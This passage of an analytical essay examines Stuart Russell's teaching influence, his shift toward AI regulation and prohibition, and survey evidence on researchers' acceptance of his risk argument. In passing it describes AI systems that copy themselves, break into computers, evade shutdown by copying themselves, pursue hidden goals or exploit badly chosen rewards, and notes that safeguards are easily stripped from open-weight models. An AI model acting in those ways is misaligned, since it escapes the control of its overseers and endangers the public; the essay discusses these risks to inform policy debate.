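A standard route planner that received the averaged costs would take the straight road without asking her. Asking is better, but a planner can find that plan only if its possible actions include asking questions. Adding this ability to every method in the table would take a research programme, and Russell and Norvig could not include results that nobody had yet produced.

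They overstate one existing result. They write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". The off-switch theorem guarantees this only for a person who never makes mistakes. Even then, a robot unsure only whether an action is worth 5 or 10 gains nothing by waiting, since the action is good either way.

### Do courses teach the new material?

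Russell wrote in 2020 that the new edition "ensures" that students understand the importance of reducing the risks. He cited a 2016 survey in *Nature* in which the book was the most widely adopted of some 80,000 computer science textbooks. But a university can use a textbook without teaching every chapter, or without using the latest edition.

Even at Berkeley, much depended on the teacher. When Russell and Dawn Song taught the introductory AI course in spring 2021, the first lecture presented his three principles and the last covered assistance games and the off-switch problem. "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI," he told the class in his closing slides. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan taught the course that autumn. Both had helped to found CHAI, and Dragan had contributed to the textbook's fourth edition, yet the course slides described the book as optional reading and "not a course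 textbook". Abbeel and Dragan may still have taught the same ideas in their own way.

In autumn 2025, an AI course at UMass Amherst gave its students almost the same warning and still recommended the third edition. That edition covers Friendly AI in chapter 26, but its first chapter has no argument against fixed objectives.

Lecturers at the University of Lübeck taught the off-switch problem in the winter of 2023 to 2024, and lecturers at the University of Hamburg did so two years later, but both sets of slides credit Russell's presentations rather than the textbook. The slides are so alike that they probably come from the same course, so they suggest one teacher's or one group's interest more than a trend in Germany. At Berkeley, Abbeel and Russell (2021) included a session on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in a graduate research course, but those students were already close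 to the people who had invented the method.

Other teachers have covered AI risk without following Russell's plan. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a large undergraduate course whose thirteenth week covers "AI Alignment and Existential Threats". Students have assignments on search, probability and machine learning, but none for that week. Harvard now has a separate course on AI safety, first taught by Boaz Barak, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Henderson (2025) offered an advanced seminar on safety and alignment, *COS 598A*, at Princeton.

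Separate courses can go much deeper than ten pages of a textbook, and they can change every year. But they mostly attract students who are already interested, and Russell wanted to reach the rest. He also can't count on universities to make such courses compulsory. *Do I Have to Take This Class?*, a review of 250 computer science degrees around the world, found that almost half of the universities offered no course on computing ethics.

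A textbook is also slow to update. Ten years passed between the third and fourth editions, and the fourth edition's section on the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is only about three pages long. Russell added an afterword to *Human Compatible* within four years. That book could also reach professors directly, including Judea Pearl, who said it had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns. This matters for the textbook too, because professors decide which edition to assign and whether their students will read the ten pages on uncertain objectives.

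## Why did he move towards regulation and prohibition?

In his books and lectures, Russell tried to persuade AI researchers to change their field. Since 2023 he has also asked governments to compel them to change it, and in 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. But in November 2014 he had written on Edge that regulating basic AI research seemed infeasible and misdirected. CSER presented this as a reply to people who feared that warnings about AI would lead to such regulation.

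### What he left open

Russell wrote "The goal is not to stop AI research" in the slides he almost certainly showed in San Juan in January 2015. He was less definite about regulation, warning that a global regulatory framework would take even longer to enact than standards within the field and adding "if it's needed" in brackets. He also named regulation as a possible defence against people who deliberately use AI to do harm. In another set of slides, probably from 2016 or later because it includes his three principles, he answered the objection "You can't control research" with "Yes, we can", on the grounds that nobody genetically engineers humans.

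He had also told GiveWell in February 2014 that advanced AI would probably be much easier to police than engineered germs. Almost anyone can splice genes into bacteria in a simple laboratory, but he expected a superintelligent machine to take a lot of equipment and expertise to build, even once people knew how. So in 2014 he objected to regulating basic research, but not to controlling a dangerous technology, and he already favoured a treaty on one use of AI.

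### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. According to GiveWell's notes, Russell said that American policy required a human operator to authorize drone strikes, but that the military could easily modify its drones to find and kill people who met programmed criteria. Such weapons only required combining existing technologies, which made them easier to build than a search-and-rescue drone. He thought a treaty was still possible because military thinkers disagreed about whether the weapons were useful.

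Russell argued in *Nature* in May 2015 that AI researchers had to take a position on autonomous weapons, because doing nothing amounted to a vote for them. That July, he and other researchers launched an open letter at the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They warned that the weapons would be cheap, would need no rare materials, and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. They also warned that a public backlash could deprive the world of AI's benefits. Russell had told GiveWell that reckless deployment would have a similar effect.

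More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun. This was easier for them to support than warnings about superhuman AI, because they did not have to accept a forecast about future machines and a ban on one application would not restrict their own research.

Russell's main argument was that autonomous weapons could let one person kill on a large scale. A thousand rifles need a thousand soldiers, but one person could launch a thousand autonomous drones, or a million. Even if each drone killed only one person, together they would be a weapon of mass destruction.

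He found that diplomats and journalists tended to picture humanoid robots from science fiction, so in 2017 he worked with the Future of Life Institute on a short film, *Slaughterbots*. In it, swarms of tiny drones with explosive charges hunt down politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the film shows the result of combining and miniaturizing existing technologies. He presented it that November at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which countries were discussing a ban.

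Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, called the film sensationalist. He argued that defences against small drones already existed, that governments would not let manufacturers mass-produce such weapons for terrorists, and that a treaty would not stop terrorists from making crude versions themselves. Russell and three colleagues replied that a treaty could prevent governments from mass-producing the weapons. Their argument about a treaty is better, because a home workshop can't make a million drones. But the treaty would have to bind the countries with the strongest reasons to refuse it.

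By the end of 2025, those countries had prevented any binding treaty to ban the weapons. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution that stressed the urgency of the problem. Campaigners had started before Russell's letter, so it is hard to say how much he contributed to that vote. He did help thousands of AI researchers publicly oppose the use of their work in autonomous weapons.

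By 2023 Russell thought that a general ban looked "politically difficult". He suggested starting with a ban on using AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, since the United States and China had both said they opposed that use of AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of that decision, though nothing shows that Russell influenced them.

### The pause letter

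In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which Russell signed. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company paused.

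Two groups of researchers criticized the letter. Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea", and he and LeCun argued against it in an online event. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study the social harms of AI, complained that the signers were worrying about hypothetical dangers while companies were already exploiting workers and deploying biased systems. The 2015 letter on beneficial AI had avoided both kinds of criticism by asking only for more research.

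### What he asked the Senate for

Four months later, on 25 July 2023, Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). All three had signed a one-sentence statement that May which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he asked for these measures:

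- Governments should license AI providers and register their hardware, their software and possibly their largest training runs.
- Providers should immediately withdraw any system that copies itself, breaks into other computers or defames real people. Systems that give guidance on making biological or chemical weapons should also leave the market.
- Every system should have an effective shutdown mechanism that also covers its copies, and the provider should have to use it if, for example, the system starts to replicate itself.
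- People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine.
- The law should forbid algorithms that can decide to kill people, including in civilian products such as an armed door camera.
- Congress should create an AI agency with power to make rules, and countries should set up an international body to coordinate their efforts.

Russell said that food safety experts had assured him there were far more regulations on sandwiches than on AI. He argued that licensing need not be a heavy burden, noting that an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open and that some 50,000 new ones still open every year. The comparison supports licensing in general but understates how demanding his own proposal was, because restaurant owners know how to meet hygiene rules. Russell wanted AI providers to demonstrate that their systems met safety criteria before release, and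 said "so be it" if this was impossible.

Russell acknowledged that no one could write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threatened human survival, or identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. Governments also could not require a safe design, as they can with nuclear reactors. He listed assistance games, his own remedy, among the promising lines of research but said the technology was far from ready to serve as a required template. He expected researchers to eventually develop provably safe AI, which governments could then make compulsory. Until then, he argued, only regulation and "a pervasive culture of safety" could prevent serious harm. In *Human Compatible*, he had not been persuaded when Steven Pinker offered a culture of safety as a reason not to worry.

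### From testing to proof

In July 2023, Russell described the forbidden behaviours mainly as grounds for taking a system off the market. By that December, in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", he wanted developers to prove before release that their systems would not cross these "red lines".

A simple calculation shows why proof asks for more than testing. Suppose a system misbehaves in a fraction *f* of cases, and a developer runs *n* independent tests without seeing a failure. The highest failure rate that the developer can't rule out with 95% confidence is given by

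(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

Even if a system passes a million tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be three in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is a poor assumption if users are trying to make the system misbehave. A proof would cover every case that meets its assumptions.

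But nobody could supply such a proof for a large language model, as Russell's own evidence implied. He had told the Senate that nobody understood how these models worked inside and that they might have acquired goals nobody could detect. He had also described how ChatGPT falsely reported that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes. Under his rule against defamation, ChatGPT would have had to leave the market at once. In effect, his safety standard would have banned the leading AI products of the time, at least until companies found another way to build them.

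Russell considered this pressure on developers an advantage, because they would have to do the research needed to make their systems predictable. Congress has not enacted his scheme.

### Locks in the chips

Requiring companies to be licensed does little to control models that anyone can download. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers a network has learned in training, so users can run the model on their own computers and alter it. In his December statement Russell said it was "trivially easy" to remove the safeguards from such models. He cited an estimate that the Russian disinformation campaign of 2016, which had cost about $20 million, would now cost closer to $1,000. He wanted every copy to register itself and contain code that would let a regulator shut it down.

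That requirement has a weakness, because someone who can remove a model's safeguards can probably remove its shutdown code too. Russell had already described a stronger approach to the Senate in July. Only a few manufacturers can produce advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments could require those chips to check each program before running it. In the simplest version, an authorized producer adds a cryptographic signature, which others can verify but not forge, and the chip refuses any program without one. In the version Russell preferred, the program comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe, and the chip checks the proof. This can work because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

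Russell preferred proofs partly because they would do away with licensing authorities, which he called cumbersome and potentially restrictive. Whoever controlled the signatures could decide what software everyone else could run. But a chip can only check a proof of a defined property, and he had just told the senators that nobody could define the property that mattered most. Chips already in use would also still run any software.

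### From a race to a prohibition

In January 2025 Russell wrote in *Newsweek* that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people in every important respect, was "a race towards the edge of a cliff". Persuasion alone can't solve this problem. Suppose two companies each believe there is a 10% chance that whoever builds superhuman AI first will lose control of it, with disaster for everyone. If one company stops and the other carries on, the first still faces the 10% risk and gives up any chance of the profits. Each therefore has a reason to continue, even if both would prefer that neither did, and an engineer who accepts everything in *Human Compatible* could reason in the same way.

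A law that binds both companies removes that reason, but the same problem then arises between countries. Russell told the Senate that agreement should be possible because every country has an interest in keeping AI under human control. He pointed to the treaties on nuclear safety and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The CFC treaty is encouraging, but it was an easier case because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. Russell estimated the value of safe general-purpose AI at about $14 quadrillion, and a country that gave it up would have no substitute.

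In October 2025 Russell signed the Statement on Superintelligence, again organized by the Future of Life Institute. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 130,000 people have signed. In a comment published with the statement, Russell said this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

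The demand would be hard to enforce. The signers do not say who would judge whether a consensus existed, or how a government would recognize a forbidden project before it succeeded. Russell had described this difficulty to the Senate two years earlier. By September 2026 legislators were trying to deal with it, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain.

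Russell's warnings became more urgent in 2026. In June, a German news report, *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), quoted him as saying that humanity was losing control of AI. According to *Not without danger* (Thickstun, 2026), OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for about a month that autumn and resumed in October. This pause was much shorter than the one Russell and the other signers had wanted in 2023, and it was confined to one company.

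In November he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year, models with published weights could be as great a threat as handing weapons to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and make biological weapons. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarizes the interview. He said nobody could contain the software once it was released, so he again proposed building a lock into chips. He also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, using a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. He admitted it would be difficult to build.

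He had said much of this to the Senate in 2023. The larger change is from his view in 2014, when he expected advanced AI to be easy to police because it would require equipment and expertise. That is still roughly true of training the largest models, but once a company has published a model's weights, others can use the model without the company's equipment or expertise.

### A society for safe and ethical AI

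Russell is also the founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its stated purpose is to ensure that AI systems operate safely and ethically, through research, policy and community building. It accepts individual members and affiliated organizations. Its name combines the concerns of two groups that had quarrelled over the pause letter, one worried about losing control of AI and the other about the harm it already does.

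The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before an intergovernmental AI summit. Speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. It met in Paris again in February 2026, at UNESCO's headquarters. Researchers submit papers to these conferences, as they would to an established scholarly society's, but the association also tries to influence legislation. After its first conference, it issued a call to action to lawmakers as well as academics.

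Russell's association partly fills the gap in international organization that he described to GiveWell in 2014. It cannot yet represent the field, because the people who join it probably share its aims already, whereas people join AAAI because they work on AI, whatever they think of the risks.

### Did he contradict himself?

The proposals Russell supported would have restricted different stages of the work:

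| Date | Proposal | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Ban offensive autonomous weapons | One use of AI |
| March 2023 | Pause training beyond GPT-4 for six months | Training |
| July 2023 | License providers and withdraw unacceptable systems | Mainly sale and use |
| December 2023 | Require proof of safety before release | Release |
| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until conditions are met | Development |

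Rules on use and release are compatible with what he wrote in 2014, because companies could continue any research they liked. The pause letter and the 2025 statement are harder to reconcile with it. AI companies do much of their research by training more powerful models, and a prohibition on development would apply to research as well as to products. Russell could reply that a training run costing many millions of dollars is hardly basic research. That distinction is fair, but he did not make it in 2014.

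Russell's reasoning changed less than his proposals did. His asteroid argument implies that anyone who has started preparing too late must either prepare faster or delay the arrival of superhuman AI. In 2023 he still doubted that larger language models alone would lead to AGI. But he told the Senate that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought AGI was much closer than before, while his own remedy was not ready. A prohibition that lasts until scientists agree on a safe method would delay superhuman AI for as long as the preparation takes.

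He also still believed that safety is part of building a machine. To extend his comparison with fusion, if physicists could not contain the plasma, few people would object to a rule against switching on the reactor.

The case for calling him a campaigner rests more on his methods. *Slaughterbots* was made to alarm its audience, and a short statement with more than 130,000 signatures is a political tool. Its condition of "strong public buy-in" is also political, and no theorem about assistance games could satisfy it. He values the technology in quadrillions of dollars, so the case for stopping its development needs much stronger evidence than his 2014 case for research, about both the danger and the chance that a prohibition would work. He has offered more evidence of the danger than of how governments would enforce a prohibition.

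### Did campaigning cost him authority?

Scientific institutions continued to honour him. The Royal Society and the US National Academy of Engineering both elected him in 2025, two years after he signed the pause letter and testified in the Senate. California magazine's *Will AI Be Humanity's Last Act?* mentions that he is on *Time*'s list of the 100 most influential people in AI, though that list measures prominence more than scientific respect.

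The elections are good evidence that his campaigning had not made Russell unacceptable to senior scientists and engineers. They are weaker evidence about AI researchers, because both bodies draw members from many fields and elect people mainly for their technical achievements. They also came before he signed the call for a prohibition that October, so they can't show how colleagues reacted to it.

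Criticism of Russell began before he turned to legislation. An undated NZ Herald article, apparently from about the time of *Human Compatible*, called him "something of an outlier in the AI community" for his warnings. LeCun and Ng had dismissed fears of superhuman AI years before they opposed the pause. In November 2026 John Thickstun, who works on machine learning at Cornell, still thought the risk to humanity was overstated. These researchers disagree with Russell about the danger, so they would have little reason to support a prohibition, whoever proposed it.

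Russell is more likely to lose support among colleagues who accept that the danger deserves research but think a prohibition unworkable or premature. They could sign his 2015 letter on beneficial AI without hesitation, but ten years later they would have to refuse to sign a call for prohibition, even if they agreed with much of his technical argument.

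## How far did his standing win over other researchers?

Russell's standing could have won over other researchers only if they heard his argument and accepted it partly because it came from him. Many clearly heard it, and surveys give a fair idea of how many accept it, but there is very little evidence on whether his standing influenced them.

Russell's conference lectures, his textbook and the signatures on his 2015 letter do not show how many researchers absorbed his argument. The letter did not include it. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that two-thirds of the machine learning researchers they surveyed in 2016 had given at least moderate thought to when machines would outperform people at every task. But a researcher can think a lot about that timing without considering what such a machine's objective would be.

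### What the surveys asked

The best evidence on how far other researchers accepted Russell's concerns comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies forecasts about AI. Katja Grace led the surveys, which questioned people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, she wrote that public statements alone could not show whether worried researchers were "a loud minority" or spoke for many others.

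One set of questions was about Russell's argument. It began, "Stuart Russell summarizes an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk," followed by an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine", his 2014 reply on Edge. The excerpt covers badly specified utility functions, instrumental goals and neglected variables, and ends with King Midas and the warning that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

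Researchers then said whether the argument "points at an important problem", how valuable it was to work on the problem today, and how hard it was. For value and difficulty, they compared it with other problems in AI. AI Impacts used the same excerpt and questions in all three surveys with published results:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey period | May to June | June to August | October |
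| People who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| **Is it an important problem?** | | | |
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| **Value of working on it today** | | | |
| Less or much less than other problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |
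| About the same | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More or much more | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| **Difficulty** | | | |
| Easier or much easier than other problems | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| About the same | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Harder or much harder | 33% | 57% | 57% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists the results as "coming soon".

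Every version names Russell but doesn't mention his textbook or his post at Berkeley. Researchers who respected him may have rated the problem higher because of his name, and those who disliked being called "denialists" may have rated it lower. Because his name appeared every time, it cannot explain the change between surveys unless his reputation also changed, which is possible because *Human Compatible* came out between the first two.

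### How much opinion moved

In 2016, 39% of researchers chose one of the top two answers on importance. The share was 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023.

Each person answered only a random selection of questions, so these percentages come from fewer people than the totals suggest. In 2023, 1,322 people answered the question about importance. For the earlier surveys, a reasonable guess is the number who answered a companion question on safety research, which was 167 in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The standard error of the difference between two surveys is

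√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where *p* is the share giving the answer and *n* is the number of people. For 2016 and 2022 this comes to about 4.9 percentage points, so the true rise was probably between 10 and 28 points. The fall of four points from 2022 to 2023 could easily be chance.

The share of researchers who considered the problem less valuable to work on than others fell from 63% to 30%. But in 2023 almost as many considered it less valuable as considered it more valuable. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full report on the later surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that researchers consider the problem important and difficult but not generally more valuable to work on than others.

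These answers are consistent. The value of working on a problem depends on the chance of making progress as well as on its importance:

value of the work = importance × chance of progress

If a researcher thinks Russell's problem is twice as important as another but half as likely to yield to effort, work on the two problems is equally valuable. Andrew Ng's objection that superhuman AI was too far away to prepare for also implies a lower chance of progress now, without denying that the problem matters.

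A researcher could also agree with Russell in this survey without believing everything he does. Someone could call the problem very important because social media companies choose bad objectives, without expecting any machine to escape human control. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That figure was the same in all three surveys, even though many more researchers came to rate Russell's problem highly. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

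Many researchers also remained suspicious of other people's fears. In 2023, 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research, even though more than half rated Russell's argument highly. Different people may have given the two answers, but someone could hold both views by distinguishing Russell's argument from the fears in films and newspapers, as he did.

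Researchers' answers depend a lot on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey with different wording, in which 36% of language-processing researchers found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. In another, from 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would end up.

### Who answered

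The surveys had response rates of 15% to 21%, so they could mislead if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping its invitations vague. In 2023 it told people only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and offered them $50. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few left when they saw questions about extinction.

In its FAQ, Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of those who replied in 2023 said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Suppose all of them gave one of the top two answers to Russell's question. Without them, the share would be

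(54 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) ≈ 49%

That is still well above the 39% of 2016, even though the 2016 figure includes any enthusiasts who answered that year.

The surveys describe junior researchers better than the established professors who were Russell's peers, because senior researchers were less likely to respond. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents, and had fewer citations. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person AI Impacts contacted.

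The surveys also had close ties to Russell's supporters. Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main funder, helped pay for the 2016 survey and the later research, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another CHAI donor, also paid for the later research. Allan Dafoe, who wrote the reply to Oren Etzioni with Russell, helped run the 2016 survey. Grace argues that she has little reason to please a funder because money for such surveys is easy to find. She and her colleagues have published the questions and anonymized answers, so others can check their analysis. The wording leans slightly towards agreement, because three of the five possible answers on importance begin with "Yes". But it leaned the same way each time, so it affects the level of support more than the trend.

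### What Pearl and Bengio said

Individual testimony, unlike the surveys, can show how researchers believed Russell had influenced their views. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities and causes, gave the clearest statement in Russell's favour. In an endorsement printed in Russell's *Human Compatible*, he wrote that the book had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns about controlling superintelligent machines. He added, "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI."

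Pearl was a leading authority himself and did not need to rely on Russell's opinion. His comparison of Russell with "outside alarmists" suggests that he cared who was making the argument, so Russell's standing may have mattered to him. But he credits the book with his conversion and mentions Russell's authority when recommending it to the public, so he may have been telling readers whom to trust rather than describing what had persuaded him. He also does not say what he believed before or did differently afterwards.

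Another endorsement in the same edition, from Yoshua Bengio, called *Human Compatible* "Essential reading if you care about our future." Publishers print endorsements to sell books, and Bengio's shows how little they can mean. Four years after the book came out, he explained how it had actually affected him.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he read the book before publication and that it made him more aware of a possible threat to humanity's existence. He understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for him and his career. He writes that reading it "had not changed my fundamental belief" that AI research was on balance heading in a good direction. He was glad that some people studied safety, and continued his own work on giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

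He had not acted mainly because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He also assumed that human-level AI would probably be quite different from current methods, so safeguards would be hard to design in advance. This is the strongest form of Ng's objection, and Russell's comparison with an approaching asteroid had not persuaded him otherwise.

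ChatGPT gradually changed Bengio's mind. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, probably without any fundamentally new design. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. During the winter and spring of 2023 he became steadily more worried, signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

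Bengio wrote this within months of the events, so it is better evidence than a memory from years later. It is also unusually frank about motives. He says researchers find it painful to think their work might be destructive, and are tempted to look for reassuring arguments. Russell had said much the same about AI researchers in 2018, but Bengio included himself.

Russell still had some part in this. Near the end, Bengio urges AI researchers to discuss "what if we succeed?", the old question from Russell's textbook. When ChatGPT led Bengio to think superhuman AI might be close, he already knew an argument that it might be dangerous.

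A simple calculation shows how the two influences could work together. Let A be the chance that superhuman AI arrives within a researcher's lifetime, and B the chance that people would lose control of it if it did. The chance of losing control within that lifetime is A × B. Suppose a researcher starts with 5% for each. Russell's argument might raise B to 30%, while ChatGPT might raise A to 50%:

- Neither: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%
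- Russell's argument only: 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%
- ChatGPT only: 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5%
- Both: 0.50 × 0.30 = 15%

The numbers are invented, but they show why a researcher might hear Russell's argument in 2019, change little, and then react strongly to a new product in 2023. Asking what share of that change is due to Russell makes little sense, because most of it depends on both his argument and the product.

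Bengio adopted Russell's warning but not his remedy. According to Fortune (2026), work at his research organization LawZero has made him very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. He is trying to build "Scientist AI", whose main purpose is to understand the world without acting in it. That is closer to the "theorem-provers" Russell described to GiveWell in 2014 than to an assistance game.

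Yann LeCun heard Russell out and did not change his mind. Researchers in the surveys read Russell's argument with his name on it, and 30% of those who answered in 2016 and 14% in 2023 said the problem he described was not real or not important.

### What else could have changed researchers' minds

The largest rise in agreement with Russell in the surveys came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot be the main reason the field's view of his argument changed, although Bengio's account might suggest it was. AI Impacts stopped collecting answers on 3 August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

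| Possible cause | When | Could it explain the rise by August 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* | October 2019 | Yes |
| Russell and Norvig's revised textbook | 2020 | Hardly |
| Better AI systems before ChatGPT | Throughout | Yes |
| New money for safety research | From 2015 | In part |
| Younger researchers entering the field | Throughout | In part |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | No |
| Warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio | Spring 2023 | No |

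ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 may have affected how soon researchers thought work on Russell's problem should start. Between the last two surveys, the share who considered it less valuable to work on the problem today fell from 40% to 30%, which is probably more than chance. But the share who called it one of the most important problems in the field also fell, from 21% to 13%. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, but researchers from the original two held very similar views to the rest. The answers about importance show no sign that the warnings by Hinton and Bengio won many people over to Russell's argument.

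Hinton was also making a different argument. As Bengio summarizes it, digital machines calculate exactly and can share what they learn far faster than people can talk, so a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass it. This is a reason to expect superhuman AI, but it does not explain why such a machine would pursue the wrong goal, which is Russell's main concern.

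Progress before ChatGPT is a stronger candidate for explaining the rise in agreement with Russell, but researchers' combined forecast for human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, even though language models and other systems improved greatly. In 2016 it gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2060. It moved to 2047 only in 2023, when agreement with Russell had stopped rising. If researchers had come to agree with him mainly because they thought such machines were closer, the date should have moved while agreement was rising.

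Progress in AI could also have persuaded researchers by giving them direct experience of the problem. A researcher who has watched a system exploit a badly chosen reward can see the point of the Midas story without relying on a forecast, and more of them had probably had that experience by 2022. This would fit the rise from 33% to 57% in the share who called the problem harder than others. The surveys did not ask researchers why they changed their answers, so this explanation is a guess.

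The arrival of younger researchers can explain only part of the rise. Suppose newcomers are *g* percentage points more likely than veterans to agree with Russell, and their share of the field grows by a fraction *s*. Agreement then rises by

s × g

AI Impacts did not publish answers to Russell's question by age, but it did for a related one. In 2023, 58% of all researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field. If the gap *g* is about 10 points and newcomers' share of the field grew by 30 points, agreement would rise by only 3 points, far less than the observed 19. The gap on Russell's own question could be wider. Answers differed less by fame. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance.

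In 2022 AI Impacts contacted people who had completed the 2016 survey or another in 2019 and gave them the same questions. If they had become more favourable to Russell's argument, newcomers alone could not explain the rise. The published summary of the 2022 survey does not report their answers separately.

New funding for AI safety probably had its effect through a fairly small group, such as CHAI's students. Most people who publish at the main conferences do not work on safety, so grants cannot have changed their views directly, but they may have done so by paying for papers and workshops that those researchers noticed. Some of the funding's effect is also due to Russell, since Open Philanthropy backed CHAI largely because of his reputation.

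The textbook's fourth edition came too late to have much effect on the 2022 survey, which covered people who had published in 2021. Most of them had probably taken their introductory AI course before that edition existed. The timing fits *Human Compatible* better, but it also fits other people's books, papers and talks on the same problem.

More frequent surveys would have helped to separate these causes. A jump in agreement just after the book came out in October 2019 would have strengthened the case for Russell, and an earlier jump would have ruled out the book as its cause. Researchers ran a similar survey in 2019, but they reworded or changed many of the questions, so AI Impacts considers much of that survey's data not directly comparable.

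There is also no baseline from before Russell began his campaign. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, but they asked when advanced AI would arrive and what risks it carried, without using Russell's argument. By the time AI Impacts first used it in a survey, in May 2016, he had been making it in public for at least 18 months, and the open letter was more than a year old. Some researchers may have changed their minds by then, and later surveys can't show what they thought before.

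### How to test the effect of his name

AI Impacts could have tested the effect of Russell's name with almost no extra work, since it already varies the wording of other questions at random. Those variations sometimes produce large differences. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds for every occupation until 2116. If a change of wording can shift a forecast by nearly 70 years, a famous name might plausibly change how important researchers say a problem is.

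The simplest experiment would show the same excerpt to everyone but remove Russell's name for a random half. Any difference between the halves, beyond chance, would be the effect of the name. The number of people needed in each half is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the share who agree, *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the other two numbers set an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. With *p* at 54%, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 390 people in each half, and detecting 5 points takes about 1,560. The 1,322 people who answered in 2023 would have been enough to detect a difference of about 8 points.

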